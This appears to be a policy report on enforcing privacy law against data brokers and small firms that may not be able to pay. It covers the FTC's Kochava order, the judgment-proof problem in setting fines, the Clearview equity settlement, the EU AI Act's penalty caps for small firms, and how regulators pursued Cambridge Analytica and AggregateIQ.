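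Shortly after the new complaint, Kochava moved its data-broker business to a subsidiary, Collective Data Solutions, so the FTC had to amend its complaint again in July 2024 to name the subsidiary. Kochava filed a third motion to dismiss, which mostly repeated its earlier arguments. Winmill rejected it in another *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) on 3 February 2025. The parties filed their settlement on 4 May 2026, about 44 months after the original complaint.

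The court spent 29 of those months deciding whether the case could go ahead. Kochava's persistence explains much of the delay, but the weak first complaint and the new subsidiary added to it. An agency that expects a company to contest its case could reduce the risk of delay by including documented harm and an estimate of the number of people affected in its first complaint.

The outcome is also a weaker precedent than its supporters suggest, because no court has decided whether Kochava broke the law. Winmill had to assume at that stage that the FTC's allegations were true, and he ruled only that they made a plausible claim. Kochava settled without admitting or denying them. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement* overstates the ruling when it describes the court as having found that Kochava's sales caused substantial injury.

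### The Kochava order beside the earlier ones

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) takes much of its structure from the X-Mode order. The table compares it with the two orders from early 2024. All three apply only to precise locations, so they exclude data that can only place a phone within a circle of 1,850 feet (about 560 metres) or more in radius.

| Term | X-Mode (2024) | InMarket (2024) | Kochava (2026) |
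|---|---|---|---|
| Main ban | Selling, sharing or using sensitive location data | Selling any precise location data; selling or sharing products that target people by sensitive places | Selling or sharing sensitive location data |
| Consent | A record of consent for all location data | A record of consent for data from its own apps, with reminders every six months | Confirmed consent for all data from suppliers |
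| Supplier assessment | Within 30 days, then yearly | Within 30 days | Within 30 days, then yearly |
| Retention schedule | Public; no longer than the purpose requires, never indefinite | Written purposes, business needs and deletion dates | Public; deletion dates required but not tied to the purpose |
| Data collected without consent | Delete, make anonymous or non-sensitive, or obtain consent; destroy products built on it | Delete, make anonymous or non-sensitive, or obtain consent | Make anonymous or non-sensitive, or prove consent |
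| Payment | None | None | None |
| Duration | 20 years | 20 years | 10 years |

A supplier assessment checks where the data came from. The broker has to ask each supplier how it obtained consent, keep the answers, and stop using any location data for which it cannot confirm consent. This could be expensive for a broker with hundreds of suppliers, and the results depend on how honestly the suppliers answer.

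Law firms disagree about how demanding the Kochava order is. White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data* calls it one of the FTC's most detailed orders on location data, while Proskauer (2026) thinks it is not groundbreaking and gives slightly narrower relief than earlier orders. The texts of the orders support Proskauer on the main terms, although some of Kochava's procedures are stricter. For example, Kochava's subsidiary must review its list of sensitive places every three months, while X-Mode must review its list every six.

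The order's list of sensitive places is shorter than X-Mode's. It leaves out prisons, union offices, associations serving racial or ethnic groups, and services for refugees and immigrants, but adds military and federal law enforcement sites. The *Yale Journal on Regulation* commentary also lists schools and childcare as omitted, but the order still covers both.

The orders' national security exemptions also differ. X-Mode's order exempts data used for national security only if the firm collected it outside the United States. Kochava's order has no such limit, so its ban does not stop the company from selling a federal agency records of Americans' visits to sensitive places for national security use. The company would still have to confirm with its suppliers that the people had consented.

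Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, may be part of the reason for the narrower terms. As a commissioner, he agreed that selling location data without consent violates Section 5, but objected that parts of the Gravy and Mobilewalla settlements were too broad. Officials who rely on Section 5 should expect the terms of orders to vary with the agency's leadership, even when the legal theory stays the same.

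### Can a broker use what it may not sell?

The *Yale Journal on Regulation* commentary, two of whose three writers are former FTC officials, makes a more serious criticism. X-Mode may not "otherwise use" sensitive location data in its products, but the Kochava order omits those words. A broker can profit from a clinic visit without selling the record of it, for instance by putting the phone's owner in a health-related audience and charging advertisers to reach that audience through its own system. The person still gets advertisements, and perhaps prices or offers, because of the visit, even though the data stays with the broker.

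Kochava and its subsidiary are not banned from using sensitive location data, but the supplier assessment limits that use. They have to stop using any supplier's location data if they cannot confirm consent, and they must delete any sensitive location data without confirmed consent or make it non-sensitive. This leaves less protection for people who did consent, perhaps by tapping a button in a weather app, but probably did not expect a broker to draw conclusions about their health. X-Mode generally can't use sensitive location data even with consent, unless it has a direct relationship with the person and is providing a service that the person asked for.

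The critics' point about retention also needs qualification. Kochava can set its own deletion dates without showing that it needs the data for that long, but when it starts collecting a new type of information, the order forbids it to keep that information indefinitely.

### What changed, and when

The best-documented changes in conduct came before the orders. X-Mode introduced a policy on sensitive places in May 2023, eight months before the FTC announced its case. The investigation may have caused the policy, but the order cannot have. Apple and Google had also barred X-Mode's SDK from their app stores after press reports in late 2020.

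Kochava told Marketing Brew that it had removed sensitive locations from its marketplace in September, presumably in 2022, a few weeks after the FTC sued (*Court dismisses FTC's suit against Kochava…for now*, 2023). If so, the lawsuit may have had an effect within weeks, with the remaining years of litigation mainly adding a binding duty. But this is the company's own account, and Winmill noted that Kochava had given almost no information about its new filter, Privacy Block, and could easily switch it off. The FTC later alleged that the subsidiary had continued Kochava's practices.

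A private class action imposed binding terms on Kochava six months before the FTC's settlement over the same conduct. The final order, issued in November 2025, required the company to filter out sensitive places, delete old SDK data it had kept for its own benefit, and check the consent notices its suppliers used. The plaintiffs kept their right to claim damages. The FTC's settlement imposed more duties and added government supervision.

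Much of the evidence about how firms behave after the orders goes to the FTC in private. X-Mode had to confirm in writing that it had deleted its old data within 60 days and its data products within 90, and file a sworn compliance report after a year. Kochava's equivalent report is not due until a year after the court enters its order. The FTC can demand more records and pose as a customer to test a firm, but it needs enough staff to use these powers.

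A leak can also put data beyond an order's reach, as in the National Public Data case. In January 2025, between the proposed and final orders against Gravy Analytics, hackers claimed to have stolen a large collection of the company's location data, and its parent company reported a breach.

### How state laws overtook the federal cases

While the FTC was litigating against Kochava, more states passed their own privacy laws. Most of these laws treat precise location as sensitive data that needs special handling, and a few ban its sale, with limited exceptions. Virginia adopted such a ban in April 2026, a month before the Kochava settlement, and Connecticut followed. California has created a system that lets residents send one deletion request to every registered data broker, and Connecticut is due to have a similar one by July 2028.

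The state sale bans are stricter than the Kochava order in one respect, because they apply whether or not the phone was near a sensitive place such as a clinic or a church. InMarket's 2024 order also applied regardless of location, but it binds only InMarket. A state ban applies to every covered company from the day it takes effect, and the regulator does not have to prove substantial injury in each case.

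The industry had also begun to change by itself. In 2022, the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade body, published voluntary limits on using and selling data about sensitive places. Proskauer concludes that the Kochava order may mostly confirm practices that some location-data firms had already adopted. The FTC's cases probably encouraged that shift, since lawyers and customers could use the orders as checklists, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the state laws.

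State bans protect only the residents of the states that pass them. Elsewhere, Section 5 of the FTC Act may still be the main protection, and the FTC has also applied it to companies selling AI products. Its main drawback is that the FTC must bring a separate case against each firm, and the Kochava case showed that a single firm can delay the process for a long time.

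## Setting a penalty when the firm cannot pay it

Unlike the FTC, European data protection authorities can fine a company for a first breach, and the fine can be many times what a small company earns. But once a fine exceeds the company's assets, raising it further makes no difference to the company. As the economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has.

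### Why a bigger fine may not deter

Shavell modelled accidents, but his reasoning also works for fines. Suppose a firm can make an extra profit, G, by breaking the law. The chance that a regulator catches and fines it is p, the fine is F, and the firm's assets are A. If the firm cares only about money, the fine deters it only when the expected loss exceeds the gain:

p × min(F, A) > G

The term min(F, A) is the smaller of the fine and the assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, uses the same expression for accidents, with the harm in place of the fine.

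A hypothetical firm has assets of €500,000 and could gain €300,000 by breaking the law, and the regulator has a 30% chance of catching it. A fine of €200,000 means an expected loss of €60,000. A fine of €500,000 raises the expected loss to €150,000, but a fine of €20 million raises it no further because the firm cannot pay more than it has. In all three cases, the firm can still expect to profit from breaking the law. To deter it, the regulator would need a better than 60% chance of catching it, or the firm would need assets of more than €1 million.

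The expected loss depends partly on what happens to the illegal profit. If the firm still has the €300,000 when the regulator acts, it can lose €800,000, and the expected loss rises to €240,000, which is still less than the profit. If the owners have paid themselves most of the money and left €100,000 in the company, the expected loss falls to €30,000.

G is only the extra profit from breaking the law, so it may be small for a firm that could sell a lawful version of its product. If a toymaker saves €20,000 by leaving out a safety filter, G is €20,000, and at the same 30% chance a fine of about €67,000 would be enough to deter it. If the whole product is illegal, G is everything the firm earns from it. Shavell found a similar difference in accident law, where a lack of assets matters less if taking proper care frees people from liability, because they then have more to gain from taking it.

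The model leaves out publicity, prison and the firm's hopes of attracting investors, any of which may matter more than the fine. It also leaves out what happens after the fine. A penalty that bankrupts a firm may end the conduct even though the threat of it did not, but National Public Data's name and web address were back in use within months of its website closing. A huge fine on a poor firm might also deter a richer one, which is a reason to announce the fine, but that doesn't help with the firm being fined.

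### What Clearview could afford

The American class action against Clearview shows what happens when the damages set by law far exceed what a company can pay. BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy law, sets damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new violation occurs each time a company collects or transmits a person's biometric data, although it recognised that the total damages could destroy a company.

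The Illinois legislature responded in August 2024 by allowing each person only one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied this limit to cases already pending. The law firm Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) adds that the court treated the statutory sums as maximums, so a judge can award less.

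Even one recovery per person would have been far more than Clearview could pay. The class's lawyers valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024. Claims from 225,000 people in Illinois at $1,000 each, or from 45,000 at $5,000 each, would have equaled that amount. The class included nearly everyone in the state whose face was on the open web.

A company also cannot pay a penalty out of its valuation. Wayne Andersen, the retired federal judge who mediated the talks, studied Clearview's confidential accounts and attested that it could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions of dollars", according to Judge David Hamilton (2026) in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*. Clearview relied on investors and on government contracts that had dried up during the lawsuit, according to the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Clearview AI, Inc.,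 Consumer Privacy Litigation*. In a bankruptcy, several secured creditors would have been paid before the class, so the victims could have reached only part of the company's assets.

### Paying victims with a share of the company

The first negotiations failed in 2022 because the plaintiffs wanted a large cash payment. When talks resumed in February 2023, both sides accepted that the money would have to come from Clearview's future success. They spent more than six months negotiating a percentage that would pay the class a meaningful amount without putting off the new investors Clearview needed.

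The parties settled on the value of a 23% stake in Clearview, or about $51.75 million at the January 2024 valuation. The class would receive its money if the company listed on a stock exchange, merged or sold itself. A court-appointed settlement master, another retired judge, could instead sell the stake to an outsider or, by 30 September 2027, demand 17% of the company's revenue since the district court's final approval in March 2025.

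The revenue option would have spared the class from waiting for a sale that might never happen, but it was probably worth less than $51.75 million. Clearview would have needed about $304 million of revenue in roughly thirty months to produce that amount, which seems unlikely for a company valued at $225 million. The district judge had approved the deal without seeing the revenue figures. Hamilton called this a significant concern and told the lower court to examine the figures if the parties reach a similar deal.

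The lawyers were to receive 39.1% of any proceeds, which would have left about $31.5 million for the class at the estimated value. Each claimant from Illinois would have received ten shares of that money, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia five shares, and everyone else one share.

In the model, an equity settlement adds some of the company's future value to the assets that victims can reach, which is better than a judgment nobody can collect. It does much less to change conduct, because a 23% share cannot make a profitable practice unprofitable when the other owners keep 77% of any value it adds. Clearview also promised no new limits on its business in the deal.

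### The objection that victims would profit from the practice

Two members of the nationwide class, represented by the campaign group Public Citizen, objected. They argued that the class would be paid more if Clearview searched more faces, although the lawsuit was meant to stop those searches. Public Citizen also argues in *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* that people would give up all their claims for something that might prove worthless. According to Wainer's *Take It at Face Value*, attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had opposed the deal in the district court.

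The objectors quoted *Injury Equity* (Schaack, 2025), a law review comment that criticises such settlements for turning victims into shareholders. Schaack proposes stricter standards for approving these settlements rather than rejecting them outright. She also proposes a market in which class members uneasy about owning part of the company could sell their shares to other members.

The Seventh Circuit rejected the objection in this case, reasoning that the class had no better offer. A trial might have used up Clearview's money before the company paid anyone, and a victory would have left the class as unsecured creditors of a bankrupt company. The judges accepted that the stake might prove worthless, but noted that it might also grow. After allowing for the companies' different resources, the court found the estimated sum in line with other BIPA settlements, which ranged from $35 million for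 Snap to $650 million for Facebook.

Hamilton replied that the strength of the moral objection depended on whether Clearview's current business was illegal, and the objectors had not identified a statute it clearly violated. A separate 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, had already closed the database to most private customers. Police had used the database to solve crimes and clear innocent people, and the judges thought weighing those benefits against the loss of privacy was up to legislatures.

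The practical answer is convincing as a way to compensate people, but it is less helpful to a regulator trying to stop the conduct. The court considered only whether a private agreement was fair, and an agreement can be fair to the victims without ending the practice. A public authority that accepted a share of a firm's future revenue would also have an awkward financial reason to keep the firm in business.

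The court nevertheless vacated the settlement on 13 July 2026 because of how the parties had divided the money. All eight original class representatives had refused the deal. The lead lawyers replaced them with four others, each from one of the states that received extra shares, so no representative spoke only for the people who would receive a single share. The judges found nothing inherently wrong with paying victims through a stake, and another deal of this kind remains possible.

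Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* reported that the decision sent the parties back to negotiate. They do not appear to have announced a new settlement by early December 2026. The first lawsuit dates from January 2020, so the class has waited almost seven years without a payment. Clearview has also not paid its fines from European regulators.

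### Two penalty ceilings for the same small firm

The GDPR caps fines for serious breaches at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU AI Act also combines a fixed amount with a percentage, but under Article 99(6) the cap for a small or medium-sized enterprise is whichever is lower. The table shows the caps under both laws for a firm with a turnover of €2 million, using the current text of the AI Act's *Chapter XII Penalties*.

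| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of turnover | Rule for a small firm | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, serious breach | €20 million | 4% (€80,000) | Higher | €20 million |
| AI Act, banned practice | €35 million | 7% (€140,000) | Lower | €140,000 |
| AI Act, transparency and most other duties | €15 million | 3% (€60,000) | Lower | €60,000 |
| AI Act, misleading an authority | €7.5 million | 1% (€20,000) | Lower | €20,000 |

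The GDPR ceiling for this firm is €20 million, more than 140 times the highest AI Act ceiling. Both laws require fines to be proportionate, so a data protection authority would rarely demand the full amount from such a firm. But it could still take everything the firm has, which the AI Act's lower ceiling would prevent.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the rule for small firms unchanged. It added a similar rule for "small mid-caps", companies that are too big to meet the official definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but are not large. They get the lower figure for most breaches, but not for banned practices.

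This creates an odd jump in the penalties for banned practices, which now include selling an undressing app. A mid-cap with a turnover of €60 million could be fined up to €35 million for selling one, while a medium-sized firm with a turnover of €40 million could be fined at most €2.8 million.

### The case for the lower cap, and the case against

Most companies in the EU are small, and many of their breaches will be mistakes. Without the lower cap, the firm in the table could face a fine of up to €15 million, more than seven times its annual turnover, for failing to tell users they were talking to a chatbot. An authority would probably ask for far less, but a cautious founder or investor might not want to rely on that. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the trade group's members consider the Act's duties for high-risk systems disproportionate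 for small companies.

Shavell's reasoning also partly supports the cap, because any part of a fine that exceeds a firm's assets adds nothing to its expected loss. Suppose the firm with €500,000 in assets has a turnover of €2 million. The AI Act's ceiling for banned practices would then be €140,000, and a 30% chance of that fine gives an expected loss of €42,000. Raising the ceiling to €35 million would increase the expected loss only to €150,000, which is still half of what the firm stands to gain. An authority also has a better chance of collecting €140,000 than several million.

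The cap protects deliberate offenders as well as careless ones. If a firm can be fined at most €140,000, the fine will not outweigh a gain of €300,000 even if detection is certain. Under the GDPR's ceiling, a detection rate a little above 60% would be enough to outweigh that gain. More generally, a single AI Act fine cannot deter a small firm from a banned practice if the extra profit is more than 7% of its turnover. A firm whose only product is an undressing app could easily exceed that share.

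New firms are even harder to fine. The percentage applies to turnover in the preceding financial year, and a firm that launched this year had none, so Article 99(6), read literally, sets its maximum fine at zero. A court might avoid that result, but an authority would be unwise to count on a court doing so when dealing with apps that can launch and earn their money within a few months.

The lower cap therefore seems sensible for labelling and paperwork but hard to defend for banned practices. Legislators evidently saw the difference in 2026, since they withheld the lower cap from mid-cap firms that break a ban. They left it in place for smaller firms, which are the most likely to sell a single harmful product.

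Daily penalties could make up for some of this because they add up until the firm complies. The 2026 amendment lets the Commission's AI Office impose them, but national authorities supervise most small deployers. The limit is also low, apparently 5% of average daily turnover, or about €274 a day for a firm with an annual turnover of €2 million.

An authority may do better to use the GDPR where it can. A product that alters photographs of real people processes personal data, so the same conduct may break both the GDPR and the AI Act. Article 99 of the AI Act requires authorities to take account of fines that other regulators have already imposed for the same conduct, so the agencies would need to agree on which of them acts first.

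### Putting more money at stake

Economists have proposed several ways to make a firm with few assets behave as if it had more to lose. One is to require insurance, as most American states do for car owners. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Uninsured, he faces an expected loss of only $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of about $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of harm he can be expected to cause.

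Insurance makes people more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are and price the policy accordingly. Otherwise it can make them less careful, because someone else will pay. An insurer could probably check whether a chatbot has an age filter, but would find it harder to tell whether staff read complaints. The law also bars firms from insuring against criminal fines and some civil penalties, so compulsory cover would do more for victims who sue than for a regulator trying to collect a fine.

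The argument for requiring insurance is stronger when the victims are not the firm's customers. Customers who know about a risk can refuse to buy or demand a lower price, which already gives the firm a reason to be careful. The people in a data broker's files and the women in an undressing app's pictures cannot put that pressure on the firm.

A government can also require a firm to hold a minimum amount of assets before it starts trading, as banks must. A bond is a version of this in which the firm sets money aside in advance and forfeits it if it breaks the law. To deter the firm in the earlier example, the total at stake would have to exceed €1 million. A bond also makes collection easier, because the authority does not have to search for the money.

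But an asset requirement excludes honest firms along with bad ones. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage, but whose expected damage is only about $100,000 because accidents are rare. Its owner might be willing and able to pay $100,000 without having millions in assets. Shavell concludes that the best asset requirement is generally lower than the harm a firm could cause. A bond also works only on firms that ask permission to trade, and Clearview would probably not have posted one in Europe.

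Another remedy is to make the owners pay. Company law normally protects shareholders from the company's debts, but courts sometimes set that protection aside, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The Clearview plaintiffs sued the company's two founders and its general counsel as well as the company. The settlement would have released all three, and the money was to come from the company's value or revenue. Suing owners therefore does not guarantee that they pay, although the threat may make them more willing to negotiate. Regulators can also act against individuals, and Shavell notes that the fear of prison can influence people who have no money to lose, though imprisonment is costly for society.

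The last remedy is to hold a richer business partner liable, as the law already holds employers liable for harm their employees cause at work. This works best when the partner can see what the small firm is doing and insist on changes. The Clearview plaintiffs tried this by suing Macy's, the department store chain, for its own use of the face search and as the representative of other private companies that had used it. Macy's had far more money than Clearview and could choose whether to keep using the service. The same reasoning could apply to a company that supplies a small firm with its AI model.

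Macy's, a Clearview customer, was a party to the settlement, but the fund was to come entirely from Clearview. Some lawyers for the original class representatives had wanted to keep pursuing the customers, but the lead lawyers chose the stake in Clearview instead. Now that the Seventh Circuit has vacated the settlement, the plaintiffs could return to pursuing the customers.

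## Acting before the firm dissolves

A company that cannot pay a fine may also close before a regulator imposes one. Cambridge Analytica, the political microtargeting firm, collapsed in May 2018, less than two months after a whistleblower's allegations made it notorious. Every fine against it and every order to change how it used people's data came after the collapse.

Cambridge Analytica was the brand name of a group of British and American companies. SCL Elections, the main trading company, was British and had 61 employees. Cambridge Analytica LLC, registered in Delaware, had an office on Fifth Avenue in New York. Alexander Nix ran both companies.

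### How the firm got the Facebook data

In June 2014 SCL Elections signed a contract with Global Science Research, which Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, had set up six days earlier. Kogan's app offered American Facebook users a few dollars to fill in a survey and share their Facebook data, including the public pages they had "liked". He used their answers to train a model that predicted personality from likes alone. The app also collected the likes of their friends, who had never seen the survey, so the model could score their personalities too. The two companies matched the scores to voter records, which let campaigns choose advertisements for particular kinds of voter.

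Half of the survey participants at first refused to share their Facebook data. The app then promised not to download their names or "any other identifiable information", but it collected each person's Facebook User ID, which leads directly to a profile. The Federal Trade Commission based its main charge on this false promise. Commissioner Phillips wrote in *Opinion of the Commission* that the app collected data from up to 270,000 users and between 50 and 65 million of their friends.

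SCL received its last batch of data in May 2015, seven months before the first press reports, so anyone acting on those reports was too late to prevent the collection. They could still try to get the data deleted and stop the firm from using it.

### Two years of warnings, then seven weeks

| Date | Event | State of the firm |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Newspapers report the use of Facebook data; Facebook demands deletion | Trading |
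| April 2017 | Nix certifies to Facebook that SCL has deleted the data | Trading |
| May 2017 | The ICO, the UK regulator, opens a formal investigation at about this time | Trading |
| March 2018 | A whistleblower and a television documentary expose the firm; the ICO searches its offices on 23 March | Losing clients |
| 3 May 2018 | The High Court appoints administrators to run the UK companies | Insolvent |
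| 4 May 2018 | The ICO orders SCL Elections to answer one man's request for his data | In administration |
| January 2019 | A court fines SCL Elections £15,000 for ignoring that order | In administration |
| November 2019 | The FTC issues a default order, which it announces in December | UK company in liquidation, US company bankrupt |
| September 2020 | The UK government announces that it has banned Nix from running companies | In liquidation |

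Facebook had to rely on the firm's word that it had deleted the data. According to the ICO (2020), SCL staff searched their servers for the data in early 2016 but were still deleting more of it from linked databases and backups in April 2017, around the time Nix signed the certificate. Investigators later found data in places including personal email accounts. The FTC concluded in 2019 that some people or organisations still had the data or models based on it.

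The ICO had legal powers that Facebook lacked, but it used them slowly. In January 2017 David Carroll, an American academic, asked SCL for all the data it held on him. SCL sent him part of it and then argued that a foreigner living abroad had no right to ask. The ICO sided with him, but its order came sixteen months after his request and one day after the administrators took over.

By then the ICO had the data, having seized the firm's servers in March. SCL's barrister told the court that Carroll's file was somewhere in 700 terabytes of material. The judge was unsympathetic because the administrators had made no real effort to get the information back. The Register's *Cambridge Analytica sister firm pleads guilty, fined £21k for failing to obey* reports that he imposed the £15,000 fine and £6,000 in costs, though the ICO's final letter gives the fine as £18,000. According to Mills & Reeve,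 the fine and costs ranked as unsecured claims in the administration, so any payment would have come out of money available to other creditors.

This was also the only fine against SCL that resulted from the ICO's efforts, and it concerned one person's file. In November 2018 the ICO concluded that the firm's wider breaches were serious enough to justify a penalty, but by then there was little point in imposing one. The administrators' valuers had put the group's physical assets at £49,400, and the best offer was £12,200, according to *Green v Group Ltd & Ors* (Mr Justice Norris, 2019).

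The search did more good than the fine. It gave the ICO the firm's data before anyone could sell it or send it abroad. When officials began returning the equipment in 2020, they destroyed data and models where necessary, so nobody had to rely on a certificate of deletion, at least for the seized copies.

But the search may also have hastened the collapse. The ICO took the group's accounting records, which made it harder for the group to pay its bills, and its servers, which the administrators needed to finish work for clients. Clients were already cancelling contracts and demanding refunds, so the firm would probably have failed anyway.

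### What Facebook paid

Facebook still existed when the authorities reached their decisions, and it could pay. The ICO fined it £500,000 in October 2018. *A Facebook Fine for the Cambridge Analytica Scandal May Not Be Big* (Meyer, 2018) explains that this was the most the law allowed because the conduct predated the GDPR. Facebook appealed and won a ruling that the ICO should disclose how it had reached its decision. The two sides then settled, and Facebook paid the full fine without admitting liability (ICO, 2019).

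In the United States, Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion. The FTC could demand money because it accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 order. The FTC had no earlier order against Cambridge Analytica, so even if the firm had been solvent, it would probably have paid nothing for a first breach of Section 5.

### Reaching Nix and Kogan

The FTC filed its complaint against Cambridge Analytica on 24 July 2019, more than a year after the company entered bankruptcy. Nobody answered the complaint, so the agency's rules allowed the commissioners to treat its allegations as true. They voted 5–0 for an order that, according to the FTC, requires the company to delete the data it collected through the app, but the company had no staff left to do so.

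Nix and Kogan could still obey an order, and both settled on the day of the complaint. They must delete the app's data and may not mislead people about how they collect or share personal information, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Approves Settlement With Former Cambridge Analytica CEO* (2019). These duties apply wherever they work next.

To hold an executive responsible under Section 5, the FTC generally has to show that he took part in the conduct or had the authority to control it. The FTC had plenty of evidence against Nix, who signed the contract with Kogan's company, approved payments, reviewed the survey questions and asked for particular Facebook data. An official who may want to pursue an executive should collect emails and contracts early, because a job title alone may not prove much.

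The British authorities used company law. The ICO passed its concerns to the Insolvency Service, the government agency that investigates failed companies, and Nix accepted a seven-year ban on acting as a company director. The ban took effect on 5 October 2020, according to LBC's *Ex-Cambridge Analytica boss banned from being a company director* (2020). The official grounds were the services Nix had let his companies offer clients, not the Facebook data. The services included "bribery or honey trap stings, voter disengagement campaigns", according to The Next Web's *Honey traps and bribery* (2020).

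This kind of ban stops someone from managing a company, but they can still work as an employee or trade under their own name. It is useful against a person who might otherwise reopen the same business under another name. The Insolvency Service has used it in similar cases, including one reported in Law360's *UK Telecoms Boss Handed 7-Year Ban For 21M Cold Calls*, where the company was also insolvent.

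Private investors had less success. Emerdata, the group's holding company, and another claimant sued Nix for £16 million, alleging in part that he had provoked the search by failing to cooperate with the ICO. Lennox's (2024) *Ex-Cambridge Analytica Exec Beats £16M Claim Over Collapse* reports that they lost in December 2024 and that the judge accepted that a linked company owed Nix $12 million. She found that he had taken expert legal advice and had good reason to resist a search with no clear limits, according to A&O Shearman's *English judgment shines light on ICO investigation into Cambridge Analytica*. Regulators therefore can't count on the threat of shareholder lawsuits to make directors cooperate.

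### AggregateIQ, which stayed in business

AggregateIQ, a small company in Victoria, British Columbia, built campaign software for SCL and placed online advertisements for Vote Leave, the main campaign for Britain to leave the EU. It came under scrutiny at about the same time as Cambridge Analytica, but it stayed in business and eventually did what regulators asked.

On 6 July 2018 the ICO sent AggregateIQ its first enforcement notice under the GDPR. The ICO relied on the rule about monitoring people's behaviour that it later used against Clearview. The notice gave the company 30 days to stop processing any personal data of UK or EU citizens for political campaigning, data analytics or advertising. The notice attracted so little attention that Mishcon de Reya's *First UK enforcement action under GDPR and the new Data Protection Act* (2018) appeared more than two months later.

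AggregateIQ appealed, complaining that the notice was too vague to follow and that Canadian officials had ordered it to preserve the same data. In October, before any ruling, the ICO replaced the notice with a narrower one that required the company to erase data about people in the UK that was still on its servers, within 30 days of the British Columbia regulator finishing its investigation or giving its consent. AggregateIQ then dropped the appeal.

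The new notice was easier to obey but covered less. It identified people in the UK by the domain of their email address, so it might miss a Londoner who used outlook.com, as a lawyer pointed out in SecurityWeek's *UK Regulator Issues Second GDPR Enforcement Notice on Canadian Firm*. Accepting that gap seems reasonable, since the company could carry out the order without guessing what it meant.

The Canadian regulators did most of the checking. They questioned AggregateIQ's owners under oath, visited its office and searched its devices. Their report, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of AggregateIQ Data Services Ltd* (2019), found that the company had often used voters' data without adequate consent. It had also left login details exposed online, which put the data of about 35 million people at risk. AggregateIQ accepted all the recommendations and swore an affidavit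 that it had deleted personal data it no longer needed. The ICO later received confirmation that the British data had been deleted.

The regulators could not threaten a fine in Canada, and AggregateIQ deleted the data about sixteen months after the first notice. Its situation probably did more to make it comply than the wording of any order. It wanted to keep its clients, its owners lived within reach of the investigators, and data from a 2016 referendum was presumably worth little to it by 2019. A firm whose main product was the disputed data would have had more reason to resist.

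### What regulators concluded about votes

No regulator in these cases found that microtargeting had swayed an election. The ICO concluded that Cambridge Analytica had not taken part in the Brexit campaign beyond some early work on the membership data of UKIP, a party that wanted to leave the EU. The records Kogan supplied were about American voters, so they could not have been used in that campaign.

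The ICO suspected that some of the data had helped to target advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election, but could not establish which data had been used for what purpose. It also found that SCL relied mostly on free, widely available software, that its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data, and that some of its own staff doubted its public claims.

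The investigators did not try to measure how people voted, so none of this proves that the advertisements had no effect. To act, the FTC only had to show that the app had made a false promise, and the Canadian regulators only had to show that AggregateIQ lacked proper consent. If they had waited for proof of electoral harm, they probably would not have acted yet.

### What an official can do in the first weeks

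National Public Data failed almost as quickly as Cambridge Analytica. Its parent company was in bankruptcy about two months after it acknowledged the breach. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that an official may have about two months to act after a scandal breaks. Most investigations need longer than that to reach a fine.

Securing the data is usually the most urgent step against a data firm, and a regulator can take it before proving a breach. The ICO needs a judge's warrant to search premises. It normally has to ask for access and give seven days' notice first, unless the case is urgent or a warning would defeat the purpose of the search. In the Cambridge Analytica case, it wrote to the firm on 7 March, announced on television on 19 March that it would seek a warrant, and searched on 23 March. The firm had more than two weeks in which it could have destroyed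 evidence.

A written order to preserve data, like the one in Canada, is cheaper but works only if the firm obeys. Copying the drives and leaving the machines behind would avoid the trouble over Carroll's file, but copying 700 terabytes takes time. Either step would have come too late to protect anyone in the National Public Data case, because criminals were already selling the files. But the firm had missed California's January 2024 registration deadline, so a check for unregistered brokers might have led officials to it months before the breach became public.

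An English court will generally freeze assets if the claimant has a good arguable case and there is a real risk that the defendant will hide or move them. The order stops owners from emptying the company but does not put the regulator ahead of other creditors. In the United States, courts usually freeze assets to preserve money for a later award, so the Supreme Court's AMG ruling has probably made a freeze harder to get in a case brought only under Section 13(b). A freeze would have achieved little against Cambridge Analytica's £49,400 of equipment.

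**Choosing who takes over.** The British government can ask a court to wind up a company in the public interest, even if the company is solvent. Norris noted that no minister had done this to Cambridge Analytica. Instead, the companies applied for administration and proposed the administrators, whose advice Emerdata had arranged. The first judge came close to appointing a public official as liquidator. Carroll later argued that the administrators were not objective enough, but the court kept them on as liquidators. A privacy regulator can't start a public-interest winding-up alone, so it would need to persuade ministers while the firm was still trading.

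**Binding successors.** The FTC's order against Cambridge Analytica binds the company's "successors and assigns" for twenty years. Most of it also binds employees, agents and anyone working with them who has received actual notice of the order, so the agency has to send copies to likely buyers and former staff. The first draft of the order gave duties to the bankruptcy trustee. The final version gave them to the company instead, because binding the trustee could have required the bankruptcy court's permission.

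Even a broadly worded order may not bind someone who acquires only a name, as the new owner of National Public Data's web address seems to have done. A regulator would have to show that the new owner had acquired the business itself, or else open a new case. UK enforcement notices are addressed to a particular organisation, so the regulator will generally have to issue a new one to a new company.

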